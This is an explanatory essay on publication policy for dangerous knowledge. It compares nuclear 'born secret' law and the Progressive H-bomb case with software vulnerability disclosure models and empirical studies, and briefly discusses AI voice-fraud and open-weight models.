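# When software becomes as dangerous to publish as nuclear weapon design

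## Why is nuclear weapon design kept secret by law?

Restricted Data is a category in United States law that covers information about nuclear weapons, about producing the special material they need, and about using that material to generate energy. This information is usually called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, without an official having to classify it. The rule applies even to a physicist who has never seen a government document and works out a bomb design from library books.

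Software has nearly the opposite custom. People who find flaws tend to publish them, usually after warning the maker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) contrasts this habit with the greater caution of nuclear security, biosecurity and cryptography. Whether some programs, mathematical methods or trained AI models call for similar caution depends on what made nuclear design special. The answer is not as obvious as the bomb's destructive power makes it seem. Outsiders have produced designs on paper more than once, and the one court case about publishing such knowledge ended with its publication.

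### From voluntary silence to statute

Physicists began nuclear secrecy themselves, without a government order. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, started asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back results on uranium fission because he feared German scientists would use them. His first attempt failed, partly because he could not persuade the French group. By June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reading American fission papers before publication and sending the sensitive ones to a short list of researchers. Journals were to print these papers later with their original dates, so that their authors would still get credit.

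Withholding research seems to have worked at least once. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a history of American classification, describes a withheld paper on how carbon absorbs neutrons, which pointed American reactor builders towards graphite. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, who noticed how little American journals were printing about the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret.

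After the war, Congress had to decide how much wartime secrecy to keep. Senator McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress dropped this distinction after hearings in which one witness said that basic knowledge and practical know-how would be very hard to separate. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada then broke in early 1946, when many in Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power. D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, wrote that the threat from the bomb seemed so singular that keeping it secret required its own legal category.

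The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the first Act and loosened its controls, but kept its principle. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new definition of Restricted Data explicitly included the design of weapons, which the old wording had not. A more important change was to the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, could declassify information only if publication would not adversely affect national security. Under the 1954 Act, it could do so if publication would not carry "undue risk", which leaves room to weigh a benefit against a danger. Title 42 of the U.S. Code still contains that test, next to an instruction to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas. American law therefore weighs the risks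 and benefits of nuclear knowledge only when deciding whether to release it, and all of it stays secret until somebody makes the case for release.

### How far "born secret" goes

Restricted Data differs from ordinary state secrets in two ways. Ordinary information becomes secret when an official decides that it meets the criteria in a presidential order, but Restricted Data is secret without any such decision. Information can also be Restricted Data even if the government neither owns it nor paid for it. A private person may lawfully generate Restricted Data, but the Act then forbids her to communicate it to anyone without authorisation. Quist notes that she could in principle lose the right to possess her own work because she lacks a security clearance.

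The penalties depend on state of mind. A person faces fines and prison for communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so (Zhang and Henderson, 2025). The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the Act. Zhang and Henderson also discuss whether the Act could reach AI systems, and whether a model itself could be born secret.

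In practice, the "born secret" rule is less strict than its name suggests. Wellerstein, quoted in Physics World, describes the 1946 statute as merely "open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret. Researchers may work openly on new ways to separate isotopes, the step that yields bomb material, until a method shows reasonable potential for producing practical quantities. Quist remarks that this information becomes secret only in "adolescence". Since 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can declare privately generated information to be Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The first such declaration, in June 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes.

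For three decades the government hardly needed to use the rule's full force, because people complied with its requests. In March 1950 *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, one of the leading physicists of the wartime project. When the Commission asked for cuts, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges after a similar request. After those three decades, a small political monthly refused a request of this kind.

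### United States v. Progressive

*The Progressive*, a magazine published in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" from Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. He worked from public material and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. His editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy did not protect the country and kept citizens out of a debate they had a right to join.

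On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the Department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The Department answered that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

The government admitted that some of the material was already public, but argued that the manuscript was dangerous because Morland had combined concepts that nobody had published together. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government. He swore that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of the weapon, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew these details.

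Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He wrote that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb, since a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a body of capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation build the bomb faster by steering it away from approaches that had delayed others. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked an elementary step in the theory of chain reactions for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test. Warren accepted that others might eventually build one, but thought that a delay could matter a great deal with weapons of mass annihilation.

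Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake. Wrongly allowing it might help bring about a thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo. He called this the "disparity of risk". He added that the public did not need the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Congress had also passed a specific statute that applied here, which he said distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers print in 1971.

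The disparity argument is powerful, but Warren never estimated how likely the catastrophe was. Without such an estimate, the same reasoning could justify suppressing almost anything with a conceivable connection to the end of the world. His opinion is more limited because he also examined the facts. He looked for the disputed concepts in the public literature, did not find them, and asked what a country could do with them. The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the opinion, and Warren held that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. The case is therefore weaker support for automatic secrecy than people often think.

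The Federation of American Scientists urged the parties to settle out of court, warning that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren tried to avoid an injunction by offering a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a chairman to review the proposed deletions. The offer failed, and he issued the injunction.

The injunction held for about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed the secret; the Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, which the *Madison Press Connection* published in full on 16 September.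 The next day the Justice Department dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported that a Justice Department spokesman said publication had made the issue moot, but left open the possibility of criminal charges. Knoll told reporters that the case had cost his magazine $150,000 so far, which he called financially "catastrophic", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article came out in November.

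The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of *United States v. Progressive, Inc* on 1 October 1979 with one word, "dismissed". No appeal court ruled on whether Congress may make a citizen's own deductions secret, and Quist knows of no other lawsuit in which the government has tried to enforce the Restricted Data rules against an unwilling private party. The case also exposed a practical weakness in this kind of secrecy, because the Department in effect confirmed that Morland had guessed right when it told the magazine which passages it could not print.

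### Two designs on paper

The government had known for more than a decade, from its own experiment, that outsiders could make substantial progress on a bomb design without secret documents. In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked recent physics graduates to design a bomb for an imaginary "Nth country", a small state with limited resources that wanted nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), an institute in Washington that collects declassified records, has published the heavily censored reports.

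David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. They could use the open literature and unclassified computing help, but had to avoid classified information. Their goal was to design a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers and that would change its standing with other states. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from an experienced designer might have revealed which of their ideas was right. They all held top-level clearances, because under the born-secret rule any weapon design they thought up would be secret as soon as they thought of it.

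The work took three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned. In 1967 the team submitted its finished design, and the laboratory judged on paper how the weapon would perform. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer and the project's editor, told them the weapon would have made an impressive bang, of the same order as Hiroshima, if anyone had built it. The official conclusion was that a government with modest means could produce a credible design from public sources.

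That result is solid but easy to overstate. The three men were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and when someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not, and they had twenty years of published physics to draw on. They said they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Morland was writing about that harder weapon, so Warren's worry in 1979 was more reasonable than it looks from the Nth Country result alone.

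In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, used only public information to write a term paper on how to design an atomic bomb. The newspapers called him the A-Bomb Kid, and according to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips attracted far more attention than the Livermore result, but a term paper is much weaker evidence than a design that a weapons laboratory has examined. He described himself as a below-average physics student, and reasoned that if he could do it then almost any intelligent person could, so the government ought to put stronger safeguards on the manufacture and use of plutonium.

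### Why paper designs did not spread bombs

Phillips's advice matched General Leslie Groves's Senate testimony from thirty years earlier. Groves, who headed the wartime bomb project, testified in November 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been the hardest task, and that building the bomb was easier once the material was there. Wellerstein reaches much the same view in his history of nuclear secrecy. According to the summary in World History Encyclopedia's *Restricted Data*, the main obstacles to a bomb are material, and the Soviet programme's bottleneck was finding uranium, not discovering how the weapon worked.

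In the Nth Country reports, plutonium was the largest expense of the hypothetical weapon. A plant to make it would have cost about $60 million at the time, plus about $10 million a year to run, including wages for several hundred people. Such a plant also needs ore and years of work, and a government can watch for it or refuse to sell it parts. Someone who copies a program faces no comparable obstacle to using it.

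Know-how was another barrier. Frank told his audiences that many people after 1945 had believed there was a secret that could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would expect real understanding to be much harder to transfer. Sociologists call what blueprints leave out "tacit knowledge", the skill people acquire by doing something and working beside others who can already do it. In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons, which the National Security Archive draws on to explain Frank's point. Weapon design depends on practical skill in engineering and electronics, and on judgement, with senior colleagues reviewing the proposals of junior ones. Even a raised eyebrow, which Livermore took such trouble to suppress, can convey a little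 of that judgement.

Written information has mattered too. Between 1955 and 1978 the United States declassified a lot of nuclear information, largely to help the civilian power industry, and some of it helped other countries' weapons work more than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy new powers over certain information that it had already released, and Quist thinks this was probably because of regret over the earlier releases. The National Security Archive, which works to get government documents released, holds that fissile material remains the most significant barrier, yet it finds it difficult to fault the judgement that design information deserves special protection. That seems about right. Secrecy about design slows down a state that also has to obtain the material, but it would do much less if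 the material were easy to get.

### Why the knowledge favours attack

The law probably singles out nuclear weapon design because almost nobody can use it to protect anyone. Difficulty doesn't explain the secrecy, since most knowledge that is hard to use is free to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe, whose paper offers a general framework for comparing how publication helps attackers and defenders, consider what would have happened if scientists in the 1960s had published detailed research on enriching uranium. India and Pakistan would both have become more able to destroy each other's cities but no more able to protect their own, because no adequate protection against nuclear weapons exists. The minor protections that do exist, such as bunkers, do not depend on knowing how to enrich uranium or build a bomb.

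Two footnotes qualify the argument. Some basic knowledge of the bomb helps defenders, such as how large the explosions are and what radioactive fallout does. A country planning shelters needs that information but not the design. A government can in principle publish the effects and keep the design secret, although in 1946 Congress found a similar distinction hard to draw in practice. The other footnote is about deterrence. When a second country acquires nuclear weapons, anyone who attacks it becomes vulnerable to retaliation, so the spread of an offensive technology can make attack less likely.

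Deterrence is a real objection to treating bomb knowledge as purely harmful, and Shevlane and Dafoe leave it unresolved. But deterrence works only when the victim can identify the attacker and strike back, and the attacker wants to avoid retaliation. It may therefore work between two neighbouring governments, but not against an anonymous group with nothing to bomb. Even between governments, cities are as exposed as before if deterrence fails.

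### The software terms and the four conditions

Applying this reasoning to software requires a few terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that an attacker knows of and the software's maker does not. A description of a vulnerability differs from a centrifuge design because the software's maker needs it to write the patch. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, and the developer cannot recall it.

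Three tests and one practical condition help decide whether a piece of software knowledge is more like the centrifuge blueprint or the vulnerability report. They come from separate writing on computer security, military strategy, the publication of risky research and the control of technology.

*Defensive value* is how much the knowledge helps those who protect against its misuse. For bomb design it is close to nil.

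*Reach* is how much the harm grows as more people have the knowledge and as attackers can hit more targets with little extra effort. One nuclear weapon does enormous harm, but every weapon needs its own supply of fissile material, which has kept the number of possible attackers small.

*Asymmetry* is how much cheaper, faster or easier it is to attack than to defend when both sides have the same knowledge. It can be large even when the knowledge has high defensive value, if defenders cannot act on it in time.

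The practical condition for secrecy is *containability*, meaning that withholding the knowledge would keep it from attackers for long enough to matter. Nuclear weapon design meets this condition only in part. Three able physicists took three years to design a fission bomb without access to secret information, and the court order blocking publication of hydrogen bomb design lasted from March to September 1979.

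## When does publishing dangerous knowledge help defenders more than attackers?

Bomb design is an easy case for the defensive value test. Most other dangerous knowledge, such as a description of a vulnerability, is useful to both sides, so the test has to compare how much each side gains. Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework for this comparison. They count only deliberate harm and protection against it, and leave out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science. A paper can therefore do badly under their framework and still deserve publication.

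### What attackers gain

An attacker gains nothing from a publication if he would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it himself or hearing about it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. How likely it is depends on who has the skill and equipment to make the discovery. Secrecy protects a lot if only people with no wish to misuse the knowledge could discover it, but much less if hostile groups employ some of the best experts in the world.

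Researchers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same result, so their own paper makes no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should ignore this argument, because if everyone in a field relies on it, the field publishes work that most of its members would have preferred to hold back. She should instead ask what she would want the whole field to do. That seems right when a field can act together, as American fission physicists did in 1940. It is less convincing when rivals are certain to publish, because a group that withholds its result then delays defenders without protecting anyone.

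Publishing knowledge helps attackers only if they can find and use it. A fraudster may never see an article in a specialist journal, or may not understand it. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, since they can learn what to avoid from the design of a detection system.

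Publication matters most to people of middling ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A first-rate intelligence service is above it, and an incompetent criminal is below it. The width of the zone depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it, so the zone has no upper limit. Some working exploit code is so easy to run that the zone extends down to "script kiddies", people who use other people's attack programs without understanding them.

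Different parts of a research project can help different groups. A new idea mainly helps strong teams that had nearly reached it. Code is more useful to weaker teams, because a strong team could write its own from the paper. A trained AI model's weights help people who cannot afford the training. A researcher can therefore publish some parts and hold back others.

The Goldilocks claim is a deduction, and the curves that Shevlane and Dafoe draw for it are not based on data. Still, it shows what people often overlook when they defend a release by saying that a hostile government could have done the same work. That may be true, but the release could also help the many weaker attackers who could not have done it themselves.

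### What defenders need

Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. A warning helps defenders most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones an attacker will find. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, the people at risk will already have thought of it, so a warning adds little.

Shevlane and Dafoe then consider how many more people will work on a fix after the disclosure, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it would be to spread. There may be no fix if the weakness is fundamental to the system, or if the attack can overwhelm any defence, as with viruses for which nobody has managed to make a vaccine. Sometimes defenders can do without a fix because they can detect and stop an attack, or punish the attacker afterwards.

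Some fixes are much harder to spread than others. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor. Replacing hardware takes money and labour at each site, and changing how people deal with each other can be harder still.

These conditions depend on one another, unlike the attacker's. A thousand volunteers looking for a fix achieve nothing if none exists, and even a perfect fix achieves little if hardly anyone can afford to install it. So knowledge has high defensive value only if defenders would otherwise lack it and can turn it into protection that the people at risk will adopt.

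### Pits, minefields and packaged software

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, compared two slogans about secrecy in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He argued that "there is no security through obscurity," a saying among computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," a lesson soldiers learned in the Second World War, are each right under different conditions. His model distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

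| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Defenders do better with secrecy in the military case and with disclosure in the open-source case. Public-domain information is so widely available that another disclosure changes little. The information-sharing case is the hardest because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. The FBI and the CIA, for example, may need to exchange facts about a suspect without the suspect learning what they know. The natural response is to share the information with only some people, which works only if the defender can distinguish them from the others.

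Whether hiding a weakness protects anyone depends largely on how often an attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in. If he survives, he will walk round it next time, and he can tell his friends where it is. Hiding the pit works well against a first attack but badly against later ones if attackers learn from each attempt and talk to each other.

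A minefield keeps the advantage of surprise for longer. Each mine is hidden separately, so an attacker who gets past one knows nothing about the next, and an attacker who dies cannot report back. A defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks gets a similar benefit, because attackers no longer know where the pits are.

Attackers have a much easier time with software sold in many copies. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, where the designer has set traps on eleven that permanently freeze the program. A hacker with only one copy would be foolish to experiment, but one with many copies can lose eleven and keep going, while other hackers around the world try their own ideas and post the results. Nobody risks injury, and each attempt takes almost no resources. When Swire wrote, the US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its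 computers.

The maker also has trouble warning only friendly users. Thousands or millions of people may need to install a patch, and some of them will share the details. An army can check who its members are and order its units to change a defence, but a software company has no such authority over its customers. According to Swire, disclosure helps most when there are many outside users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make them act.

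Some secrets are still worth keeping even in computing, such as passwords and encryption keys. Swire adds hidden surveillance, because an intruder can carry out a whole attack without learning where the camera is.

The weak point of the model is that it requires an estimate of how much attackers learn from each attempt. Adam Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought this was harder to estimate than Swire allowed. He also thought that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that attackers need weeks when they need days. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make.

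Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, made a more basic objection on the Full Disclosure mailing list. Swire had concluded that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. Aitel answered that people know whether somebody stole their chair today but not whether somebody hacked them, and suggested that Swire consider not publishing. His point about detection is good, but it probably strengthens the case for disclosure. A homeowner who hides a pit can see that someone has found it, whereas a company that never notices an intrusion may go on relying on a secret that attackers learned long ago.

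### A software flaw, a master key and a voice

The case for disclosing an ordinary software vulnerability is fairly strong under both models. Software has a constant supply of vulnerabilities, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers have a fair chance of finding it themselves. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore find a reasonable argument for disclosing vulnerabilities, at least after the maker has had time to prepare. If attackers would soon have found the vulnerability anyway, this is Swire's open-source case. Otherwise, disclosure helps both sides a lot and belongs under his information-sharing case, where timing and audience matter much more.

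In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key locks used in many apartment buildings, offices and hotels. Each lock opens with either the occupant's own key or a master key that opens every door. Blaze showed how someone with a single ordinary key could work out the master key. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" except to give up master keys. That fix takes away a convenience that owners want, and it requires replacing locks by hand all over the world.

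Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute to a clash of cultures, since Blaze came from computer security, where people tend to treat disclosure as a service to users. Letting users "make decisions for themselves" helps only if they have a decent option. The owner of a building with valuable contents could pay for separate locks, but most tenants could do nothing about the weakness, so publishing it had low but not zero defensive value. The main uncertainty in applying Swire's model is whether burglars already knew the trick. If they did, publication changed little. If they didn't, this looks like Swire's military case, because burglars gained much more than owners. Either way, the weakness might not have stayed secret for long, since tenants can study their own locks as often as they like.

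In the third case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone and trick the company into sending them money. They exploited people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, rather than a lock or faulty code. This habit is useful, and no company can send out an update to correct it. If people stop trusting voices, they will also doubt genuine calls.

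Publishing the technique might still help someone build a detector of artificial speech. Shevlane and Dafoe see two problems with relying on such a detector. It would have to monitor telephone calls, which would be expensive, and it would sometimes flag ordinary conversations. Attackers could also use it to improve their fakes. The developers of Grover, an AI model that writes fake news articles, ran its output through their own detector and found that the articles that passed were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of them.

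A working tool for copying voices therefore looks like Swire's military case, since it helps fraudsters much more than their victims. But a warning about the fraud teaches attackers little, and a company can respond by having staff call back on a known number before they send money. So whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers depends on what exactly someone publishes, even within the same topic.

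Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that the voice case is typical of AI, because AI systems can replace people in social life, where problems are slow and expensive to fix. They tentatively conclude that openness brings smaller security benefits in AI research than in computer security. They give only a few examples, so their conclusion is better used as a warning against applying the rules of software disclosure to AI than as a general rule for AI.

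### What happened after disclosure

Arguments like these cannot settle how large the two effects are. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on vulnerabilities that the finder had announced to everyone with attacks on vulnerabilities reported through a more limited channel. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms.

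Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack on any given day. These effects were larger when many other vulnerabilities were being disclosed, perhaps because attackers picked moments when security staff were busy. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure. The two researchers explained in the LSE Business Review that attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities both began and ended sooner.

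An earlier chapter by Ransbotham and Mitra, in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III*, edited by Bruce Schneier (2013), apparently draws on the same alerts, from 2006 and 2007. Of the 1,201 vulnerabilities in the sample, 532 had appeared on a public forum and 669 had not. Ransbotham and Mitra took details such as the type of defect and the difficulty of attack from a public database to account for differences between the two groups.

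To measure the spread of attacks they fitted an S-shaped curve,

N(t) = P / (1 + e^−(Rt − D)),

where N(t) is the number of firms that attackers have reached by day t, P is the number they reach in the end, R is the steepness of the rise and D is the delay. Immediate disclosure brought the curve forward by about 12 days and raised its ceiling slightly.

The chapter estimates the risk of a first attack with a Cox model, a standard method for measuring how a factor changes the chance of an event on each day, given that it has not happened yet. It reports a 49.7% increase in risk, but that figure is the model's raw coefficient, 0.497, and the usual conversion gives an increase of about 64%. Attack volume was about 3.6% lower with immediate disclosure, a small benefit that the 2015 article did not confirm.

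The data have important limits. Ransbotham and Mitra counted a vulnerability as immediately disclosed if it had ever appeared on a public forum, even if the finder had told the maker first. This probably made the measured differences smaller. Because alerts record only attempts, the results do not show how many attackers got in or how much damage they did. Finders chose how to disclose, and the database may not capture every reason for their choice.

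All 960 firms were customers of a security company. Ransbotham and Mitra thought attackers might well turn to people without such protection when the customers' defences improved. If so, an average across the customers could make full disclosure look better than it is for everyone else. They also did not measure the cost of urgent repairs, and noted that security staff could not prioritise the worst problems if every vulnerability were urgent.

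Mitra and Ransbotham's best evidence for disclosure is that attacks ended earlier. They reason that attackers give up on a vulnerability when it stops working, so defenders must have adopted countermeasures sooner. They did not observe the countermeasures directly, but their explanation fits an early burst of attacks with no rise in the total. They therefore decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. That caution seems justified, although 12 days matter a lot to a firm that needs two weeks to install a patch.

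Ransbotham and Mitra's chapter also reports that attacks spread faster and reached more firms when an attack signature, the pattern a detection system uses to recognise an attack, was available at the time of disclosure. For the risk of a first attack, the coefficient for signature availability was more than twice the one for immediate disclosure. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that attackers learned from the signatures, which would mean that a defensive tool had helped attackers. Another possibility is that people write signatures first for the vulnerabilities they expect attackers to use.

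Selective channels did better in a related study. Some companies pay researchers for vulnerability reports and pass them to the software's maker. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, which also used two years of alerts, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey found that attacks on vulnerabilities disclosed this way were less likely, spread more slowly and involved fewer attempts.

A patch can also reveal a vulnerability, even if the software's maker never publishes a description of it. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that patched vulnerabilities attracted more attacks on average than either secret ones or published ones without a patch. A likely reason is that attackers can study a patch to see what it repairs, then target people who have not installed it.

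### Pressure on the maker

Supporters of full disclosure also argue that software makers can ignore private reports of flaws, so publication is needed to force them to act. Fixing old software costs money and wins few customers. One trade journalist wrote in 2000 that "bug fixes have no profit margin" and that only the threat of a public relations disaster kept makers honest.

In *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, Nizovtsev and Thursby model disclosure as a game between well-meaning users (white hats) and attackers (black hats). Anyone may find the same vulnerability by chance, and once one person has found it, others will too. A black hat who finds it attacks users quietly, one at a time. A white hat always tells the software's maker but must decide whether to tell the public too. The maker weighs the fixed cost of a patch against the damage that further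 attacks would do to its reputation, and may decide that tolerating a few quiet attacks costs less.

Suppose a white hat publishes. All the black hats now attack, and she may be one of the victims. Her expected loss is

ε × C × B / W,

where C is the damage from one attack, B is the number of black hats and W the number of white hats. The factor ε is slightly below 1, because the attack comes after a delay and people mind a later loss less. The mass attack then forces the maker to release a patch, and the game ends.

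A white hat who finds a vulnerability and keeps quiet avoids the immediate mass attack that publishing would trigger. But black hats keep finding the vulnerability one by one, so secret attacks increase while the software's maker does nothing. Another white hat may also publish it, which would trigger the mass attack anyway. Silence is less attractive when vulnerabilities are easier to find or there are more black hats, and more attractive to white hats who care less about the future. Depending on these factors, every white hat publishes, none does, or each publishes with some probability.

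In Nizovtsev and Thursby's model, when white hats would choose to publish a flaw, banning publication makes all of them worse off, because attacks that exploit undisclosed flaws last longer and do more total damage. Nizovtsev and Thursby therefore oppose prosecuting people who disclose flaws. Their result depends partly on the assumption that all white hats are identical, so what is best for one is best for all. Real users differ, and a bank that can respond within an hour may welcome a disclosure that ruins a small shop.

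A more serious limitation of the model is that Nizovtsev and Thursby assume the point in dispute, namely that a mass attack makes the maker patch at once and that the patch protects everybody immediately. Their result about when disclosure is worthwhile therefore depends on publicity having this effect. As evidence that it does, they cite a 2004 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues, in which instant disclosure led to more attacks but also made makers issue patches faster.

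The argument that publication puts pressure on someone to fix a problem works only if there is someone to pressure and they can fix it. That assumption fails completely for the master key, and the same is true of the imitated voice. Publishing the master key attracts burglars, but no company can stop them by sending out new locks overnight.

Nizovtsev and Thursby also tried a version in which the maker promises a fix within a set time. White hats then have less reason to publish, because staying silent no longer means waiting indefinitely for a fix. Suppose the deadline is 30 times the average gap between two discoveries. If half of all possible finders are white hats who would publish, one of them almost certainly will before the deadline. If only one in a hundred is, the chance is 26%, and in the remaining cases users get a patch without a mass attack. A shorter deadline reduces the time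 for secret attacks and makes early publication less tempting.

### How coordinated disclosure works

*Coordinated disclosure* is one such compromise. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to the software's maker, or to an intermediary such as CERT, a US centre that handles security reports. The maker then has a limited period to write a patch. The public is told when the patch is ready or when the period ends, typically 45 to 180 days after the maker learns of the vulnerability, according to Ransbotham and Mitra's chapter. Many people call this practice "responsible disclosure", which implies that anyone who does something else is irresponsible.

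The private period keeps the information from attackers while the software's maker is best placed to use it. Publication then tells users why they should install the patch. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, which knows that its customers will find out even if it ignores the report. If makers believe that finders will publish at the deadline, finders rarely have to publish a vulnerability that has no patch.

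A long deadline gives attackers more time to find the vulnerability independently, while a very short one may expire before a careful maker has finished the patch. Nizovtsev and Thursby favour short periods, but in their model a maker that decides to write a patch always finishes it at once, so the model can't account for the harm of rushing. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, waiting protects users much less, and they have a stronger claim to an early warning.

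The finder can also decide how much to reveal. A warning that explains how to switch off the affected feature gives users some protection without handing attackers an exploit, so attacks tend to come later. But Nizovtsev and Thursby point out that a disclosure with too little detail no longer pressures the maker to fix the flaw.

Coordinated disclosure depends on a maker who can produce a fix and a cheap way to deliver it. If Blaze had given lock companies six months' notice, the old locks would still have been in the doors when the six months ended. Advance notice of a better voice-copying method might give banks time to change how they approve payments, but nobody could notify everyone who answers a telephone. OpenAI borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure for the staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but it was unclear who would produce a fix there too.

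Even for ordinary software, telling only the maker about a vulnerability leaves users undefended until the patch arrives. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest telling trusted security companies at the same time, so they can start blocking attacks on their customers. Nizovtsev and Thursby are more doubtful about closed groups. In their model, a group contains the same share of black hats as the general population, so sharing a vulnerability inside it speeds up secret attacks and is worthwhile only if the other members work on a fix. A group that vets its members should do better, but each new member might leak the secret, and customers of companies outside the group get no protection from it.

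## How does harm grow when many people can use an attack on many targets?

Each new member of a closed group could leak its secrets or use them. Reach, the second test, depends on how many people hold the knowledge and how many targets each can hit. Bombs and computer programs differ on both counts.

### The number of holders

Suppose n people hold some dangerous knowledge, and each has the same small chance p of using it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that a particular person leaves it alone is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one use during the year is therefore

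1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a million, this probability is about 0.1% for 1,000 holders, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. When it is small, it is almost exactly n × p, so ten times as many holders means about ten times the risk. It levels off later only because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

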